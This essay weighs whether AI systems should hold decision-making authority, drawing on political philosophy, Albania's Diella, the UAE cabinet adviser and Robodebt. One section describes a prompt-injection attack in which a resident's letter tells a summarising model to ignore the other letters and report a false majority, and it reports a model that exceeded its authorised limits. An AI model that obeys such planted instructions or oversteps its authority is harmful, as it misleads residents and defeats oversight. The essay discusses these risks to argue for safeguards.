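The argument for giving the final say to those who know best is much older than AI. Plato argued on similar grounds that philosophers should rule, and the philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". John Danaher's 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy* considers what happens when algorithms take the place of the wise.

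### Some decisions are better than others

The town's table partly supports this premise. Every resident gains from both Y and Z, so the council would be making a mistake by almost any standard if it built nothing. But which of the three projects is best depends on the standard, and even an AI that knew everyone's gains perfectly would need somebody to choose that standard.

Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others. In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, he points to disasters that people of nearly every moral outlook want governments to avoid, such as famine, war and economic collapse. The case for AI authority is therefore strongest when the task is to avoid such a disaster, and weakest when people disagree about what counts as a benefit. Many decisions involve both a disaster to avoid and a disagreement about benefits. In an epidemic, an AI might forecast how many deaths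 closing the schools would prevent, but no forecast can determine how many weeks of schooling are worth losing to prevent one death.

### An AI could identify the better decisions more reliably

An AI that is right more often than any single voter may still be right less often than a majority vote. Suppose one of two options is better, and each of 101 voters has an independent 55% chance of choosing it. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is right about 99.9% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. An AI that is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than each of the 101 voters but less accurate than their majority.

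The theorem also implies that a majority can be less reliable than a single voter. If a popular misconception lowers each voter's chance of being right to 45%, the majority vote of 101 people is right only about 16% of the time. And if all the voters follow the same chatbot's advice, their majority is exactly as reliable as the chatbot. A council that wants voters to act as a check on an AI therefore needs voters who didn't get their opinions from it.

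The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks real electorates are often closer to the bad case. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that a single vote hardly ever changes an election, so people have little reason to study policy before voting. Those who do follow politics closely often behave like fans of a sports team, noticing only the evidence that favours their side.

Even if Brennan is right about voters, it doesn't follow that an AI would do better. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* gives some evidence on how well language models understand legislation. Six models read 15 Romanian bills and guessed the reasons the sponsors had given for them. Another model then rated from 1 to 5 how closely these guesses matched the official reasons. The three stronger models averaged about 4.6 and the three weaker ones between 3.75 and 4.

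All six models did well on standard bills, such as those that put an EU directive into Romanian law. For politically unusual bills, they invented plausible reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the stronger models, tended to find the right kind of argument but support it with wrong dates or made-up article numbers. A legislator who knew little about the subject would struggle to notice these errors.

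Newer models may invent less, but the test has a more basic limitation. An official memorandum contains the reasons politicians gave in public, which may not be their real reasons or good ones. A perfect score would show that a model can write like a ministry official, but not that it can tell a good law from a bad one. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model's choices with those officials made in past decisions whose results are known.

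### The AI would do as instructed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. A town council is far less able to test a model than the model's developer is, so it might not discover such a problem until the model was already making decisions.

Even an obedient system can follow the wrong person's instructions. If a language model summarises residents' letters, one resident could add a sentence to their letter telling the model to ignore the others and report that most residents want X. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a chapter of a doctoral thesis, Gudiño-Rosero simulates such attacks on AI-written group statements, using opinions from a 2023 deliberation in the UK. An attacker can try to amplify one viewpoint, suppress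 others or redirect the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero also tests a defence that combines a detector for hidden instructions with extra training for the model.

An obedient system can also do harm when its instructions leave something out, as with the AI Economist's planner, whose score did not include how hard people worked. So this premise holds only if the council writes good instructions, the system follows them, and nobody else can change them.

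### Better judgement justifies authority

Estlund rejects this premise. A doctor may know better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but she is still not entitled to operate without his consent. Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". In his view, one person has authority over another only if that authority can be justified in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" excludes unreasonable views, such as racist ones, but still allows a wide range of disagreement.

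Any list of experts will meet reasonable objections. Well-educated people might share a bias that nobody has identified yet, so others can reasonably refuse to be ruled by them. Members of one group can likewise refuse to be ruled by an AI if they have a reasonable doubt about whether its training data favour another group, without having to prove that it does.

A defender of AI authority can reply that Estlund's conclusion depends on who counts as qualified. If a system had made excellent decisions for twenty years, its defender could call anyone who still rejected it unreasonable. Some people also reject majority rule, and democracies bind them anyway. Estlund answers that giving everyone an equal vote needs less justification than rule by experts, because it doesn't require anyone to accept that other people's judgement is better than theirs. This seems right, but it only places the burden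 of proof on defenders of rule by experts, and a good enough record might meet that burden for some decisions.

Brennan agrees that being competent doesn't give anyone the right to rule, but he thinks people can lose that right by being incompetent. Suppose a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The man can object even if the court selected the jurors fairly, because they took away his freedom without doing their job. Brennan argues that an ignorant electorate wrongs people in the same way when it imposes an important decision on them, and that better-informed citizens should have more influence if this works better in practice.

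But the right of the man in this example to a competent jury doesn't allow the cleverest person in the courtroom to sentence him. An AI and the people who run it would also have to meet Brennan's standard.

One idea that Brennan has defended could be a natural job for an AI. Everyone votes, takes a short test of basic political facts, and reports details such as income and age. Statisticians then estimate how the public would have voted if everybody had passed the test, and that estimate decides the matter. Suppose the town uses this method for a vote on a new park:

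| | Residents | In favour | Passed the test | Passed and in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 40 | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| Tenants | 60 | 21 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 30 | 21 |

In an ordinary vote, the park loses by 49 to 51. Of the people who passed the test, 90% of the homeowners and 30% of the tenants support the park. If the rest of each group would vote in the same proportions once informed, support would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 54, and the park would win. But if one of the three tenants who passed and supported the park had opposed it, the estimate would be 48 and the park would lose. Each of these tenants' answers counts as six votes because only ten of the 60 tenants passed. The estimate also assumes that tenants who passed differ from other tenants only in what they know, which nobody can check from the table.

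Danaher adds a problem that is more serious for machines than for human experts. He thinks a legitimate procedure must let people take part and understand the reasons for a decision, and a complex algorithm may allow neither. He doubts that it would be enough to have people review the algorithms, improve people's own abilities, or form partnerships between people and machines. The AI Economist's tax schedules, which its designers could not explain, are a good example of this problem. Officials also give bad explanations for their decisions, but others can question them, find the mistake and replace them.

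A community may authorise an AI to make certain decisions, as parliaments authorise central banks to set interest rates. The AI's good judgement would be a reason to delegate, but the AI's authority would come from the community and last only as long as the community could revoke it. Revoking it could become difficult if a few companies held most of the knowledge and computing power needed to make those decisions.

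### Whether the losers accept the decision

Whoever has the final say, some people won't get the decision they wanted. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it as legitimate anyway "losers' consent." Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI can increase it. They recruited 181 US participants online to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic applicants.

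The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. About half had a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and their views on work with a version of Park and colleagues' AI interviewer. About half of those interviewed, and about half of the rest, then saw a display that placed other people who had been interviewed on a line, based on a language model's prediction of how strongly they would support the proposal. They could read about these people's experiences and listen to clips of their interviews. Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote.

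The table shows the effect of the display on people who had not been interviewed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Understanding how others reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 |
| Sense of having been heard | 0.29 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 |

The effects on understanding and trust are fairly large. Those on compliance and feeling heard fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and there was no clear effect on support for the policy. The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but it also weakened the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants may have felt more invested and so reacted more strongly when they lost.

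The decisions and the majorities behind them were simulated. The researchers chose which real interviewees to show each participant so that the participant would lose. A supporter of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw a crowd that mostly supported it. At least one participant suspected, partly correctly, that the percentages weren't real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the others.

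The experiment shows that real voices can increase trust in a decision that no majority made. A government could use such a display to explain a fair decision or to make an unfair one look fair. AI systems are good at changing people's minds in conversation, so a council that lets an AI explain its own decisions can't treat people's acceptance as proof that the decisions are legitimate. The council would also have to let outsiders verify the count.

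The participants had little at stake because no wage or hiring rule actually changed. Losing a simulated vote is also easier to accept than living next to an unwanted project for thirty years.

### Public support for AI in office

Survey results on AI in government vary widely. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people whether they would like to reduce the number of members in their national parliament and give those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour, including 66% in Spain, but 69% in the UK were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were opposed. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, however, nearly two thirds said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

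The questions probably explain part of the difference. IE University asked about having fewer politicians, which many people would welcome whoever replaced them. Also, whoever holds a few seats in a parliament doesn't have the final say, because the other members can outvote them.

A real election gives better evidence than a survey. In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, as the "AI mayor" candidate. He promised to use AI to analyse the city's data and help set its policies.

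| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroyuki Abe, the sitting mayor | 34,603 | 80% |
| Toshihiko Takahashi | 4,457 | 10% |
| Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 | 9% |

Matsuda would have held the office himself, so even his voters weren't choosing to give a machine legal authority. Some may just have wanted to vote against a mayor who was certain to win. The result suggests that a small minority will vote for a candidate who promises to rely on AI, but AI has improved so much since 2018 that the figure may be out of date.

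### What Albania's virtual minister has decided

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the cabinet member in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts (Tirana Times, 2025). The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main task as assessing every bid independently and objectively. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

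Diella never had the legal authority these announcements implied. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a minister. The decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so he kept the final say.

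There is no public evidence that Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has decided any tenders. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj says in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) that nothing made public shows it has become an autonomous decision-maker. Its record comes from its original job as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a video message in Diella's name in November 2026 claimed more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and help in issuing more than 160,000 documents. These services may be useful, but the figures only measure how much people used the assistant. The same message described procurement as a new task.

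The government's plans have also become more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so firms no longer have to collect papers for every bid. In *Rama*, an article on the Albanian news site 24 Ore, the prime minister says a procurement process run entirely by AI is a dream of his and is complicated. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

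Albanian sources disagree about when AI will enter procurement:

- The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from 7 October 2026, has the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, saying that its use will begin within the autumn.
- Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice, gives her aim as the autumn of the following year. The notice apparently dates from September 2026, so this would be autumn 2027.
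- On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system called Gjoni, as Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported. He said it would "soon" join Diella in procurement, and that next year's budget would include the new procurement system.

Autumn 2027 is the safer date, because Rama was still describing the systems' procurement work as yet to come when autumn 2026 was nearly over. Some parts of that work, such as preparing documents, might start earlier.

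### The agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and oversees it. In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under restrictions that included house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the agency's heads of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The director and her deputy are charged with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme.

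As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that the High Court later replaced the former director's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a requirement to report to the police twice a month. The tenders that prosecutors consider suspect do not include any for Diella's development.

The allegations still matter for Diella because they describe ways to rig a tender that an honest AI might not prevent. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* says prosecutors suspect that officials favoured certain companies through unlawful selection criteria. Suppose a tender for school computers requires bidders to hold a certificate that only one firm has. An AI that checks every bid perfectly against the criteria will choose that firm. If its instructions allow it to question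 the criteria, it could warn that the requirement is unusual, but the warning would help only if someone acted on it.

Prosecutors also suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death, to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Impartial scoring of bids would not have protected him. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government whom 24 Ore quotes in *OCCRP*, says the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees their integrity. The people who write an AI's instructions can take bribes, even though Rama is right that the AI itself can't.

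### An AI adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a formal but advisory role in its cabinet, so ministers keep the final say. In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The Cabinet AI Advisor, which dates from September 2026, has 32 AI assistants.

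The number of assistants shows how large the system is but not how well it works, and the system is too new for anyone to know whether its advice has improved decisions. To find out, the government could publish what the system recommended, how often ministers followed it, and how the decisions turned out. Cases where ministers disagreed with the recommendation would be the most informative. A council could run the same test by having its officials write their own recommendation before they see the AI's.

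Limiting AI to an advisory role keeps people in charge, but it doesn't determine whom those people answer to. Residents of the town can vote out a council that relies on bad advice, but residents of the United Arab Emirates don't elect their cabinet, so the same software would have a different political effect there.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how much damage automated decisions can do even without advanced AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a sign of overpayment.

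Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. In a simplified benefit system, she receives $500 a fortnight while unemployed, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 that fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings and receives 13 × 500 = $6,500. The system then averages her $26,000 over the whole year, so she seems to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. On that basis she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight, and the system bills her for $5,850 that she doesn't owe.

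The rule is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't have one. Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told a later royal commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

The people affected had to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier. Those who didn't reply could receive a debt based on the average. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled on appeal that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't challenge them in a higher court or apply them to everyone else, so the same calculation continued to produce debts for thousands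 of other people. The government conceded that such debts were unlawful only in November 2019, in a court case that one recipient brought with the help of legal aid lawyers.

A weak appeals process can also make a bad system look accurate. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 debt notices, 40,000 of them wrong, and only 5% of the people with wrong notices appeal. If they all win, the agency can report that it had to correct just 2% of its notices. The actual error rate is 40%, which the agency could estimate by having independent staff recheck a few hundred notices chosen at random.

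### When a human signature means little

A common safeguard is to require an official to approve each decision. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the test events. Those with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted those instructions.

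Carelessness is only part of the reason. Suppose an official has eight hours to review 200 recommendations, or 2.4 minutes each. If the system is right 98% of the time, four are wrong. If she catches two of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the 196 correct ones, or about ten, only two of her roughly 12 rejections are justified.

The manager could reasonably conclude that the reviewer should overrule the system less often, even though she saved two people from a wrong decision. If she wrongly rejects a recommendation, she is responsible for the mistake, but if she approves a wrong one, she can blame the software. After a few months of this, she may approve everything without using her own judgement.

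Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be aware of automation bias. Awareness probably isn't enough when an official has two minutes per case. An agency can test its reviewers by mixing in recommendations it knows are wrong with the real ones and counting how many they catch. If they catch few, the agency should either give them more time and information or stop describing the decisions as human.

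The official also needs a realistic way to say no. If rejecting a recommendation takes an hour of paperwork and approving it takes one click, the agency has in effect given the system the final say.

### Checks for judging an arrangement

A council, court or voter can judge a proposed role for AI by asking five questions. The answers should name people and procedures.

1. Who sets the objective? This includes the standard of benefit, the weights and limits, and the list of options, since whoever writes the ballot can decide the result. If the town buys a system that adds up points, it has chosen X before the system has run. The council should vote on these settings in public, and the supplier should not be able to change them later without another vote.

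2. Who can inspect it? Outsiders need the instructions, a record of past decisions and a way to run test cases. In October 2025, DW found that the Albanian government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. A supplier may have good reasons to keep some information secret, but it can still let an independent auditor see it. If nobody outside the agency may look, a promise that the system is fair has little value.

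3. Who can appeal? An appeal should go to a person who did not make the original decision and has the power to change it. It should be affordable, and the agency should have to prove its case before it collects any money. When an appeal reveals an error in the rule, the agency should correct every case the rule affected. People also have to be safe when they appeal, as the alleged kidnapping in Albania shows.

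4. Who can switch it off? The council needs the legal right to stop the system and a way to keep working without it. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to calculate a benefit or score a bid, it may keep using a faulty system because it has no alternative. It can test this by running the service without the AI for a week each year.

5. Who answers for harm? Software can't pay compensation or resign. The actor Anila Bisha is seeking €1 million because, she says, the government used her face and voice for the virtual minister without her consent. Her claim names the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company and Rama as defendants. An arrangement should say in advance which of several such parties would pay, and the person responsible should have had enough power to prevent the harm.

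Good answers to four of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fifth. Anyone who knew Robodebt's averaging rule could have found its flaw by hand. Tribunal members did find it, but for more than two years their rulings helped only the people who had appealed.
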